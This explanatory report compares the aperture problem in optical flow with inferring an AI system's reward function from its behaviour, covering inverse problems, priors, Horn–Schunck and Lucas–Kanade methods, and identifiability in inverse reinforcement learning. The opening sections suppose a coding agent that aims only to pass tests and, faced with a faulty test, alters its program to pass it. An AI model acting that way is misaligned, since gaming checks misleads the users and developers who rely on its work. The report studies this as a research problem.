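# The aperture problem as a model for inferring an AI system's objective from its behaviour

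## Two problems in which local evidence is not enough

The aperture problem is a limit on how much a small view of a moving object can reveal about its motion. For example, a long vertical edge, dark on one side and light on the other, might move behind a card with a round hole in it, with the ends of the edge hidden. Someone looking through the hole can measure that the edge is moving to the right at 2 centimetres a second. It could also be rising at 3 centimetres a second, or sinking at 5, and the view would be the same, since one stretch of a straight edge looks like any other. The viewer can therefore measure the motion at right angles to the edge, but not the motion along it.

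Computer vision faces the aperture problem at every point of a moving image, because measuring motion at a single point is like viewing it through a tiny hole. Optical flow is the apparent velocity of the brightness pattern at each point of an image. Horn and Schunck (1981) explain in *Determining Optical Flow* that this velocity has two components, but the change in brightness at a point gives only one equation for them. To solve for both, they assume that neighbouring points mostly move alike.

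Local evidence can also be insufficient when someone tries to infer an AI system's objective from its behaviour. Suppose that a coding agent, an AI system that edits programs and runs their tests, has completed a thousand tasks, each time producing a working program that passes every test. Its goal may be to write programs that do what the user wants, or it may be to make the tests pass. As long as the tests are sound and the easiest way to pass them is to write a working program, both goals lead to the same action at every step, so another thousand tasks of the same sort will not show which goal the agent has. If a test is wrong, however, an agent with the first goal reports the fault, while an agent with the second changes the program until the faulty test passes.

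### Inverse problems and priors

Both cases are examples of what mathematicians call inverse problems. The *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024) defines a forward problem as going from causes to effects, and an inverse problem as going from effects back to causes. Bednarski and Roith (2025), in *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems*, write this as d = F(m), where m is the unknown quantity, F is the forward process and d is the data. The task is to recover m from d. In a CT scan, m is the density of the tissue at each point of the body, F is the passage of X-rays through the body, and d is how much each ray has weakened when it reaches the far side.

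In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for such a problem to be well-posed. A solution must exist for any data, there must be only one, and it must change continuously with the data, so that tiny measurement errors cannot change it much. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed.

Most inverse problems of practical interest are ill-posed, and what can help depends on how they are ill-posed. Bednarski and Roith use differentiation to show instability. Adding a ripple with a height of only 0.01 but 100 waves to a curve over an interval of length 1 barely changes how the curve looks, but it changes the slope by as much as 6.3. A less noisy instrument would reduce this kind of error. Schönlieb and Shumaylov (2025), in *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems*, describe a failure of uniqueness, in which there may be infinitely many solutions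 because there are more unknowns than equations. Reducing noise doesn't solve this problem, which is why even a perfect camera pointed at the same hole would not show whether the moving edge is rising.

The coding agent is another case, because many different objectives fit its conduct. Jan Leike and colleagues note in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that an objective that scores everything at zero always fits, since it makes every action equally good.

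To get one answer out of such a problem, something has to come in from outside the data. In the language of probability this is a prior, a statement of which values of the unknown are likely before anyone looks at the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each candidate m by the probability of the data given that m, and the product ranks the candidates. In the language of optimisation the outside ingredient is a regulariser, a penalty that a method adds to its measure of misfit so as to favour some solutions over others. The two are closely related. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and if the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the most probable m is the one that minimises

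|d − F(m)|² / (2σ²) − log p(m),

where p is the prior. The part with d in it measures the misfit, and −log p(m) is the regulariser.

When many values of m fit the data equally well, the prior alone determines which one is chosen. For the edge behind the card, a prior that favours slow motion gives an upward speed of zero. If a patch of texture beside the hole is visibly rising at 3 centimetres a second, a prior that favours neighbouring things moving together gives that speed instead. The view through the hole provides no evidence for one prior over the other, even with another hour of footage.

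### From behaviour to reward

For an agent, the forward process is decision-making. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards, has a standard notation for this process. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) sets out the notation before turning to the inverse question. A state describes the situation at one moment. For the coding agent, it might be the text of the program and the latest test results. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as editing a line or handing in the work. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the rules for what each action leads to, usually given as probabilities. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

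The reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to taking action a in state s. It is the formal stand-in for an objective. The standard model has the agent pick the policy with the highest expected value of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards. A state from which it can collect 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

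An action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and an observer sees only the choice that results from both. Cao and colleagues regard separating immediate from future reward as the fundamental challenge of the field. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives an everyday example of how one action can serve several goals. A chef who sends a cook to fetch two raw eggs is one step closer to a frittata, but also to a soufflé.

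Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the attempt to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether optimal decisions reveal the coefficients of the cost function they minimise, and economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in machine learning in 1998. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell named two uses for a solution. One is apprenticeship, where a machine learns a skill by inferring a demonstrator's reward function. The other is to find out what a natural system is optimising. Arora and Doshi, in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), report that Russell had in mind models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell also identified the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy,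 meaning that the same observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions.

Meanwhile, economists built a parallel field called dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields and find that they independently arrived at much the same mathematics and the same difficulty, which is that several reward functions can explain the same set of choices. The methods are still useful. In what Rawat and Rust believe to be the largest published application, researchers at Google inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But a route planner needs only a reward function that leads to good routes, and several different ones may do that equally well.

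In nearly all of this work, and in early thinking about AI alignment, the observed party is a person. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a plan in which a machine observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences and then tries to improve the world according to them. Amin, Jiang and Singh likewise study an agent that acts on behalf of a human in a series of tasks and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the human with a poor choice. In this report, people observe an AI system instead. The equations are the same, but different assumptions are reasonable, because people can draw on a lifetime of being human when they guess what another person wants and have no comparable familiarity with an AI system.

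Developers know the signal they trained a system on, but they may still have to infer its objective. A developer who rewarded a coding agent for passing tests may have produced one that aims to write working programs or one that aims only to pass tests, because during training, too, the programs that passed were mostly the ones that worked.

### Why a forecast of familiar behaviour is not enough

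One can predict the coding agent's next thousand ordinary tasks without inferring its objective, by recording what it does in each kind of situation and expecting more of the same. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning or behavioural cloning, and it doesn't assume that the agent pursues anything.

A reward function that reproduces people's past behaviour can be wrong and still predict what they do until the situation changes. Cao and colleagues make the point through the Lucas critique, which the economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. An economic model fitted to past behaviour summarises people's decision rules, which were their best responses to the government policies of the time. If the policies change, the decision rules change as well, so the model fails when a government wants to use it to predict the effects of a new policy. Predicting the new behaviour requires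 the right reward function, one that captures what people were trying to get.

Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could hardly show how drivers would respond to a lower one. Economists therefore estimated drivers' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A record of behaviour alone could not have produced this forecast. But if the economists chose the wrong preferences among those that fit the old data, the mistake could go unnoticed until the tax changed.

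With AI systems, the situations that matter most are often ones that nobody has on record. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes monitoring for goals that might otherwise go undetected as an understandable key aim of alignment research, but it criticises how researchers do this, including their assumption that goals can be listed and tested for. This criticism also applies to reward functions. Describing a system by a reward function means saying that it behaves as if it were accumulating that reward, and the description is useful only as far as its predictions hold.

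Knowing a system's objective is not enough to predict its behaviour, because behaviour also depends on the system's beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments to maximise a known measure of benefit. Both the system and its observers know exactly how each treatment turns out in the patients seen so far. The system must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a given level. One internal model of the world that fits all the observations puts the average benefits of the two treatments for these patients at 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Another that fits equally well puts them at 0.8 and 0.4. The system would choose the second treatment under the first model and the first treatment under the other, and its past behaviour does not reveal which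 model it has. The paper also shows that observation can sometimes rule out certain decisions in a new environment, provided the system is competent and chooses what it believes to be best, but in this example observation rules out neither treatment.

### What a comparison has to answer

Baker and colleagues build on the common description of vision as "inverse graphics" by calling the understanding of other people's actions "inverse planning". They note that this problem is ill-posed, "just as in vision", and that solving it requires strong prior knowledge of what goes on in agents' minds. Their comparison is with vision in general. Comparing goal inference with the aperture problem in particular connects two separate literatures, and no published work appears to have done so.

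Both problems are ill-posed, but this is a weak similarity because so are most other inverse problems, including CT scanning and deblurring a photograph. A useful comparison has to state, for each problem, what is unknown, what the observer measures, what the measurement leaves undetermined, what the prior assumes, and what justifies the prior.

For a moving edge, the unknown is a velocity with two components, and the measurement is a change in brightness, which leaves the motion along the edge undetermined. The prior assumes that velocity varies smoothly from point to point. Horn and Schunck justify this on physical grounds, pointing out that we mostly look at opaque objects of finite size, which move rigidly or deform, so neighbouring points on them have similar velocities. They also expected trouble where one object passes in front of another, because the assumption is false there. Poggio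 and Torre (1984), in *Ill-Posed Problems and Regularization Analysis in Early Vision*, included the computation of motion in a set of ill-posed problems that they described as inverse optics. Poggio and Koch write in *Ill-Posed Problems in Early Vision* that the regularising constraints come from a physical analysis of the problem.

When inferring an AI system's objective, the unknown is a reward function, and the best possible measurement is the system's complete policy in a known environment. For one standard model of the agent, Cao and colleagues prove exactly which reward functions are consistent with that policy. Justifying a prior over those reward functions is much harder. In the aperture problem, a prior can rest on the fact that the parts of a solid object move together, which anyone can check without computing optical flow. It is not obvious what independently checkable fact about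 AI systems would make one reward function more likely than another that explains the same behaviour.

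## How image motion is recovered when one equation leaves two unknowns

A camera records brightness, so recovering motion from its images requires an assumption that links brightness to motion. The usual one is that a point on a surface stays equally bright as it moves.

### One equation per point

Write E(x, y, t) for the brightness at position (x, y) and time t, and suppose that the pattern there is moving u pixels to the right and v pixels upwards per frame. After a short time dt, the same piece of the pattern has reached (x + u·dt, y + v·dt). If its brightness is constant, then

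E(x + u·dt, y + v·dt, t + dt) = E(x, y, t).

For a small step, the left side is close to E(x, y, t) + Ex·u·dt + Ey·v·dt + Et·dt. Here Ex and Ey are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, rightwards and upwards, and Et is the rate at which it changes over time at a fixed pixel. Subtracting E(x, y, t) from both sides and dividing by dt gives the brightness equation:

Ex·u + Ey·v + Et = 0.

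A program can estimate Ex and Ey by comparing neighbouring pixels within a frame, and Et by comparing the same pixel across two frames. That leaves u and v as unknowns. Horn and Schunck derive the equation by assuming flat, evenly lit surfaces that never pass in front of one another. It can fail when those assumptions don't hold, for example when a shadow crosses a wall.

It helps to picture every possible velocity as a point on graph paper, with u running across and v running up. The brightness equation then describes a straight line, the constraint line, and every velocity on it explains the measurement equally well. The line lies at right angles to the brightness gradient (Ex, Ey), which is the direction in which brightness rises fastest. The point on the line closest to zero is the normal flow, the part of the velocity that points along the gradient. Bruhn and Brox (2009), in *Variational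 Optical Flow Estimation*, give a formula for it that amounts to

normal flow = −Et·(Ex, Ey) / (Ex² + Ey²).

Where the gradient is zero there is no line at all, and any velocity fits.

Suppose a pattern moves 2 pixels right and 1 pixel up per frame, so its velocity (u, v) is (2, 1). At one point on a vertical edge, the brightness gradient is (1, 0), so brightness rises by one unit per pixel to the right and doesn't change vertically. The motion lowers the brightness at that fixed point in the image by 2 per frame, so Et = −2. The equation becomes u − 2 = 0, which gives u = 2 but leaves v undetermined. The normal flow is (2, 0).

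At a second point nearby, the edge is slanted and the gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Here Et = −(0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1), which is −2 again, so the equation is 0.6u + 0.8v = 2. Substituting u = 2 gives 0.8v = 0.8, so v = 1, and the two constraint lines cross at the true velocity, (2, 1).

This calculation takes u from one point and uses it at another, so it assumes the two points have the same velocity. If the first point belonged to an object moving at (2, 0) and the second to a different object moving at (1.2, 1.6), the camera would record the same numbers. The lines would still cross at (2, 1), a velocity that neither object has.

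### Why corners settle the question and edges do not

In 1981, the year of Horn and Schunck's paper, Bruce Lucas and Takeo Kanade published a method that makes this assumption within a small window. A window of 5 by 5 pixels supplies 25 brightness equations for a single pair of unknowns. Because of noise, no velocity satisfies all 25 exactly, so the method picks the u and v that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. They are the solution of

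(ΣEx²)·u + (ΣExEy)·v = −ΣExEt

(ΣExEy)·u + (ΣEy²)·v = −ΣEyEt,

where each Σ adds up the values for all the pixels in the window. The sums on the left form a 2 by 2 matrix. For a window holding just the two points in the example, the equations are 1.36u + 0.48v = 3.2 and 0.48u + 0.64v = 1.6, and the solution is again (2, 1).

The rank of the matrix is the number of independent directions in which the measurements constrain the velocity. On a straight upright edge, all 25 gradients are (1, 0) and the equations reduce to 25u = 50 and 0 = 0, so the rank is 1. Extra pixels along the edge average out the noise in u but add no information about v. On a blank wall, the rank is 0. At a corner, where edges in two directions meet, the rank is 2 and the velocity has a single solution.

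Real images are noisy, so the matrix rarely has a rank of exactly 1, and its two eigenvalues are a more useful guide than its rank. They measure how tightly the data constrain the velocity in two perpendicular directions. In the example, they are 1.6 and 0.4. If the second gradient were (0.995, 0.1), almost parallel to the first, the smaller eigenvalue would be about 0.005. An error of 0.01 in Et at the second point would then shift v by 0.1, compared with 0.0125 for the gradient (0.6, 0.8).

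The matrix contains only spatial gradients, so a program can compute it from a single frame. Someone measuring optical flow can therefore tell in advance which points will give a full velocity and which will give only normal flow. Programs that detect corners in photographs use much the same test.

A window has to be large enough to include edges that run in different directions, but small enough to stay on one object. In the middle of a large blank region, no reasonable window works.

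### Horn and Schunck's smoothness prior

Horn and Schunck's method gives each pixel its own velocity instead of using windows. Many sets of velocities fit the data, so the method chooses among them with a smoothness prior, based on the fact that neighbouring points on a solid object mostly move alike. Horn and Schunck write that there would be little hope of recovering the velocities if every point could move independently. They point out that an earlier method, which assumed a constant velocity within each region, can't handle a rotating object, whose points move faster the further they are from the centre.

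The method minimises a total error with two terms:

∫∫ [ (Ex·u + Ey·v + Et)² + α²·(|∇u|² + |∇v|²) ] dx dy.

The first term measures how badly the velocities fit the brightness data. In the second, |∇u|² and |∇v|² are the squared rates at which u and v change across the image, so the term is large when neighbouring points move differently. In Bayesian terms, this term is the negative logarithm of a prior under which large differences between neighbours are improbable. α² sets how much smoothness counts. Horn and Schunck recommend making it roughly equal to the expected noise in Ex² + Ey², so that it matters mainly where the brightness gradient is weak.

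Minimising the total gives two equations for every pixel, each involving the pixel's neighbours. Solving them all at once is impractical. Bruhn and Brox calculate that for an image of a million pixels the full matrix would take up 16 terabytes. Horn and Schunck instead start with all velocities at zero and improve them in repeated passes. If ū and v̄ are weighted averages of the neighbours' current velocities, the new values are

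u = ū − Ex·(Ex·ū + Ey·v̄ + Et) / (α² + Ex² + Ey²)

v = v̄ − Ey·(Ex·ū + Ey·v̄ + Et) / (α² + Ex² + Ey²).

The bracketed expression in the numerator is the error that the neighbours' average velocity would produce in this pixel's brightness equation. For the upright edge, the gradient is (1, 0) and Et = −2. If α² is 0.25 and the neighbours' average is (1.5, 1), the error is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the new u is 1.5 + 0.5/1.25 = 1.9. The new v is 1, the same as the neighbours' average, because Ey is zero. The pixel's own measurement moves u most of the way from 1.5 to 2 but does not affect v, whose value may have come from a corner many pixels away.

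In a blank region both gradients are zero, so each pass sets a pixel's velocity to the average of its neighbours' velocities. The passes converge on a solution of Laplace's equation, which also describes the steady temperature of a metal plate with fixed temperatures around its rim. If everything around the region moves at one velocity, the inside ends up with that velocity too. Velocities spread inward from the border gradually, so Horn and Schunck advise using more passes than there are pixels across the largest blank region.

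If the surroundings move at different velocities, the method blends them. For example, if five blank pixels lie in a row between a stationary pixel and one moving at 6 pixels a frame, the method, applied to that row alone, fills in speeds of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This is sensible if the row lies on a single surface that is stretching or turning. If it lies between a wall and a passing van, nothing in the scene moves at 3, but the blank pixels contain no evidence against that speed. A squared penalty of this kind on a reward function would likewise make rewards change gradually between neighbouring situations, whether or not the true objective does.

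Bruhn and Brox explain that if the image isn't uniform, the total error has a single minimum that changes continuously with the data, so the problem is now well-posed in Hadamard's sense. That condition is slightly too weak. In an image made up entirely of vertical stripes, every gradient is horizontal. Adding the same vertical speed to every pixel then changes neither the fit to the brightness data nor the differences between neighbours, so there are still infinitely many minima. Smoothness can spread information about vertical motion from one place to another, but no part of this image contains any. Horn and Schunck's procedure would give v = 0, but only because it starts from zero.

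### How well it worked

Horn and Schunck tested the method on synthetic images, for which they could calculate the true velocities. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and showed a smooth pattern of overlapping waves, with about 1 per cent noise. In the first test, the whole pattern moved at a constant velocity. With two frames, the estimates had more or less settled after 32 passes. Their errors were about 10 per cent, and they tended to be too small. Horn and Schunck then ran one pass for each new frame. After 16 frames, the errors were about 7 per cent, and the average estimated velocity over the whole image was within 1 per cent of the true velocity. New frames help because their noise is independent and because the moving pattern brings gradients with different directions to each pixel.

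Horn and Schunck also tested their method on a cylinder and a sphere, each turning by about 5 degrees per frame. As they had expected, the worst errors were at the occluding boundary, the outline where an object hides what is behind it. They argued that the effect of these errors was limited because the boundary is a line, so its share of the pixels shrinks as resolution rises.

Bruhn and Brox compare several methods on a harder test, a computer-generated flight through Yosemite with moving clouds. They measure the angle between the true and estimated values of (u, v, 1), which reflects errors in both speed and direction. Normal flow alone has an average error of 55.56 degrees. Horn and Schunck's method reduces this to 13.29 degrees, or 7.17 if the images are first blurred slightly to suppress noise. Lucas and Kanade's method, with the same blurring, has an error of 8.79 degrees. On this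 sequence, both methods of using information from neighbouring points are far more accurate than normal flow alone, and the choice between them matters much less.

### Slow and smooth motion in human vision

People also face the aperture problem, because each cell in the early stages of the visual system responds to only a small part of the scene. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) proposed in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* that human vision deals with it by assuming that slow motion is more likely than fast. With this prior, even the image of upright stripes has a single most likely motion.

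Their model treats measurement noise as Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the prior over velocities as a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation σp. Combining them by Bayes' rule gives Lucas and Kanade's equations with σ²/σp² added to both ΣEx² and ΣEy². When this ratio is 0.1, a single measurement at the upright edge gives 1.1u = 2 and 0.1v = 0. The estimate is (1.82, 0), where the prior has set the vertical speed, which the data left open, to zero.

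For the window with two gradients, the same ratio gives (1.88, 0.94), about 6 per cent too slow. If the image's contrast is reduced to a tenth, the gradients and the changes over time shrink tenfold, so the sums in the matrix shrink a hundredfold while the ratio stays at 0.1. The estimate then drops to (0.28, 0.14), about a seventh of the true speed, because the prior has more influence when the image is fainter.

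Human errors follow this pattern. People judge a faint pattern of moving stripes to be slower than a bold one, and Weiss and colleagues suggest that this may be why drivers speed up in fog. People also misjudge direction. A thin slanted rhombus moving horizontally appears to move horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat one appears to move horizontally at both. The sides of the thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so their constraint lines stay close together for a long way, and some slow diagonal velocities nearly satisfy both. When the image is faint, the small mismatch counts for little, so people see the slower diagonal motion.

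Weiss and colleagues showed three people faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a cursor. The model fitted their answers closely. It has one adjustable number, the ratio of σ to σp, and changing that number tenfold in either direction did not change the overall pattern. The model also reproduced a range of published illusions that earlier researchers had needed several rules to explain, although Weiss and colleagues adjusted the number for each experiment.

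If slowness were the only preference, a circle sliding sideways would appear to change shape, because each part of its outline would seem to move only at right angles to itself. An earlier and more general model in *Slow and Smooth* (Weiss and Adelson, 1998) therefore penalises both the speed at each point and the differences in velocity between neighbouring points. A rigidly sliding object has no such differences, so the model assigns its motion a fairly high probability.

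It is less certain whether people have a prior for slow motion. Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for it. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review of such priors, calls the assumption reasonable because most objects are still or move slowly. But *Contrast dependency and prior expectations in human speed perception* (Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès, 2014) found that the slowing effect of low contrast weakened at high speeds. The simple Gaussian model does not predict this, because it reduces all speeds by the same proportion.

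In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) offer a different explanation. They trained a small neural network on 64,000 clips of photographs sliding in eight directions at eight speeds. Every speed was equally common, but the network still developed a bias towards slow speeds. They traced the bias to a link between speed and contrast in natural images. The faster a scene moves past an opening, the more its brightness varies during the clip, so low contrast is a sign of slow motion.

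To test whether a prior for slow motion or a link between speed and contrast explains the illusions, Rideaux and Welchman showed eight people faint stripes and stripes whose speed fluctuated around a constant average. The fluctuation makes speed harder to judge without lowering contrast, so a prior for slow motion should make those stripes look slower. Rideaux and Welchman concluded from the results that the link with contrast accounts for the illusions. The earlier experiments could not settle the matter because both assumptions lead to much the same judgements about faint images, so inferring a visual system's assumptions from its answers is also an underdetermined problem.

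### The barber pole

A barber's pole is a cylinder with spiral stripes that turns about its upright axis. The stripes move sideways, but people see them moving up or down. The psychologist Hans Wallach studied the effect in 1935. The earliest treatment of the aperture problem that Adelson and Movshon (1983) mention dates from 1911.

Suppose the stripes slope down from left to right at 45 degrees and the surface moves to the right at 1 pixel per frame. Along a stripe, the brightness equation reduces to u + v = 1. The true velocity, (1, 0), satisfies it, and so does (0, 1), which is straight up. The slowest solution is the normal flow, (0.5, 0.5).

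The recovered motion is wrong where a stripe meets the side of the pole. The pole's outline stays still, which suggests u = 0, and combining this with u + v = 1 gives (0, 1). The end of the stripe looks like a corner moving straight up, and a method that looks for corners will treat it as one of the most reliable points in the image. But nothing painted on the pole is moving up. The apparent corner combines measurements from the outline and the painted surface, which move differently.

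On a tall pole, most of the visible stripe ends lie along the two long sides, so most of the seemingly reliable points give the same wrong motion. Weiss and Adelson's model weights each measurement by its certainty. For stripes behind a long rectangular opening, it gives motion along the opening's length, which is also what people see. Behind a round opening, the stripe ends have no common direction, and both the model and people get the normal flow. In the University of Liverpool's *Barberpole Effect*, a single set of stripes moves to the right behind a mask, and the apparent direction in each hole depends on the hole's shape.

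In a model of this kind, higher contrast or a longer view narrows the range of likely velocities, so better data would only increase confidence in the wrong answer. Information about depth can help. In a 1989 experiment described by Weiss and Adelson, Shimojo and colleagues used stereoscopic depth to make the stripes appear to lie behind the opening. People then tended to see motion closer to the normal flow, even through a rectangular hole, presumably because their visual systems treated the stripe ends as a product of the frame. Weiss and Adelson say their model cannot account for this without a better way of selecting which measurements to combine.

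### Priors that allow sharp borders

Horn and Schunck's penalty makes this selection problem worse at borders because it squares the differences between neighbours. Between the wall and the van, a single jump from 0 to 6 adds 36 to the penalty, whereas six steps of 1 add only 6 in total. The method therefore replaces a sharp border with a gradual one whenever the data allow it.

One remedy is to cap the penalty for each pair of neighbours. With a cap of 4, the single jump adds 4 and the six steps still add 6, so the sharp border is now the better solution. Michael Black and P. Anandan developed this kind of robust penalty in a 1996 paper on flow that is smooth only in pieces. However, the total error may then have several minima, so a program can settle on a poor one. Bruhn and Brox's guarantee no longer applies, because it requires the error to be strictly convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and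 a capped penalty is not.

Another remedy is to look for borders in the image, since an object's outline often appears as a change in brightness or colour. *Dense Flow from Adaptive Correspondence* (Hsieh and Yu, 2026) describes a 2008 method by Xiaofeng Ren that uses contours to decide which pixels to group together when estimating motion. But a painted stripe is also a contour, even though the surface on both sides of it moves together. Telling an outline from a stripe requires some knowledge of what objects look like.

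### Priors learned from scenes with known motion

Current estimators acquire that knowledge through training. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues explain in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026) that these estimators learn mostly from synthetic scenes, because marking the true motion of every pixel in real footage isn't feasible. One standard dataset, FlyingChairs, shows rendered chairs moving over photographs, and another, FlyingThings3D, shows everyday objects moving in three dimensions. The program that renders a scene can also output the true motion of each pixel. Training adjusts a neural network until its estimates match that motion, and the network learns whatever regularities of motion the scenes contain, without anyone having to write down a smoothness penalty.

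Like older methods, many networks refine their estimates in repeated steps. *Learning Optical Flow Field via Neural Ordinary Differential Equation* (2025) notes that classical optimisation methods inspired this design.

Hsieh and Yu's estimator, FATE, learns from synthetic scenes which pixels are likely to move together. It places a coarse grid of points over the image and, for each pixel, uses the image's appearance to assign weights to the nine nearest grid points. It then estimates one motion for each grid point by matching the two frames, and gives each pixel a weighted mixture of those motions. In the middle of a white wall, the weights spread out so that featureless pixels share evidence. Near the edge of a moving object, the weights concentrate on one side. Part of the training discourages averaging two different motions into an intermediate one that belongs to neither object, which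 is the error Horn and Schunck's method produces between the wall and the van.

Hsieh and Yu trained FATE only on the chairs and objects, then tested it on Sintel, an animated film, and KITTI, a set of driving scenes. On the harder version of Sintel, its average error was 2.10 pixels, compared with 2.56 for WAFT, the estimator it builds on. On KITTI, FATE's average error was 3.11 pixels and WAFT's was 3.49.

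Their analysis of WAFT's errors also bears on Horn and Schunck's argument that boundaries do little harm because they are thin. On that version of Sintel, visible pixels near motion boundaries made up 3.6 per cent of all pixels but contributed 10.7 per cent of the error. Pixels that were hidden or out of view in the second frame made up 8.4 per cent and contributed 42.5 per cent. These pixels have no match in the second frame, so an estimator has to infer their motion from other parts of the scene. FATE made its largest improvements there, cutting the average error from 12.88 pixels to 10.93, but that was still more than ten times the error in the easy regions.

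A learned prior depends on the scenes chosen for training. *GenOpticalFlow* (2026) describes a method that creates training examples from single photographs by moving a virtual camera sideways. The researchers match the camera's movements to the typical motion in their target dataset, in effect setting the prior by hand, because unsuitable movements could teach the network the wrong distribution.

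Reijalt and colleagues tested how well such priors carry over to real video, using 8,204 pairs of frames. Across all the models, better scores on the standard benchmarks generally went with better results on real footage. But among the models that beat RAFT, an influential estimator from 2020, further gains on the benchmarks came with no improvement, or even worse results, on real video. Training on more synthetic scenes did not necessarily help. The researchers suspect that some models have become specialised, since the distances things move in FlyingChairs closely resemble those in Sintel.

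They could discover this because people can check motion directly. For 1,000 of the frame pairs, annotators marked where five recognisable points had moved. When other people marked 100 of the points again, their answers differed by only 0.58 pixels on average.

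## How a reward function stays undetermined by behaviour

Nobody can label an agent's true rewards the way annotators label the motion of a point, so it matters more to know exactly which reward functions fit the agent's behaviour. Which ones fit depends on how the agent turns rewards into actions, and the simplest assumption is that it never makes a mistake.

### An agent that always takes a best action

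Suppose an observer knows the environment and has watched an optimal agent long enough to know what it does in every state. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, fits whatever the agent does. So does a reward of 1 for doing what the agent already does and 0 for everything else. (The reward of 1 has to be the same in every state, since an agent would give up 1 in one state to reach another that gave 1,000.) Cao and colleagues discuss both kinds of reward and conclude that very little can be learned about the rewards of a strictly optimal agent.

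An observer can exclude the constant reward by assuming that the agent chooses at random among equally good actions. An agent that always takes the same action in a given state must then have a single best action there. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this assumption and work out which reward functions remain. An observer can construct one by choosing any number v(s) as the value of each state s, then setting the rewards so that the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state equals v(s) for the actions the agent takes and is lower for all others. The agent behaves the same whether the other actions are slightly worse or disastrous.

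Optimal behaviour also gives only coarse information about the reward function. With two states and two actions, the best choice in each state is one action, the other or both, which makes nine possible patterns, but the reward function has four numbers that can each vary continuously. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) uses a count like this to show that optimal behaviour generally doesn't reveal how the reward function ranks the policies that the agent rejects.

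### An agent whose choices are noisy

Occasional lapses give an observer more to work with. If an agent takes one action 99 times in 100, the alternative was presumably much worse, whereas a 60–40 split suggests there was little in it. Cao and colleagues therefore study an agent that maximises the expected discounted sum of

r(s, a) − λ log π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, and λ is a positive number. The term with λ in it is a bonus for unpredictability. Averaged over the actions, it comes to λ times the entropy of the choice, which is 0 for an agent that always does the same thing, 0.50 for an 80–20 split and 0.69 for an even one. Such an agent is called entropy-regularised. It takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. As λ shrinks towards zero, it becomes the strict optimiser again.

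Economists usually explain noisy choices differently, with an agent that always takes the best action but whose rewards include random amounts the observer can't see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that if these amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, no record of states and actions can distinguish the two kinds of agent. Results about one therefore also apply to the other.

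To find the reward functions that fit a noisy agent, write Q(s, a) for everything that action a brings in:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, E averages over the places the action might lead, and V is the value function, which now includes the bonuses. The best policy for this agent is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The value V(s) is λ times the logarithm of that same sum, so the policy can also be written as π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Taking logarithms and multiplying by λ gives

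λ log π(a|s) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The observer can measure the left side. The right side mixes the immediate reward with the values of the present and next states, and the observer knows none of these. Solving for the reward gives the formula in Cao and colleagues' first theorem:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[v(s′)] + v(s).

(This v is a function of the agent's state and has nothing to do with the vertical speed v of a point in an image.)

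This shows that the agent's true reward function has this form, with v equal to V. The theorem also shows that for any function v, the formula gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy.

To see why, take the r that the formula gives and try v as the value function. In Q(s, a), the terms with v(s′) cancel, which leaves λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Then

λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = v(s),

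because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. No other function does. If two solutions differed by at most D in any state, discounting would shrink the difference to at most γD, and since γ is less than 1, D has to be 0. That makes v the value function for these rewards, and the policy that goes with it is π.

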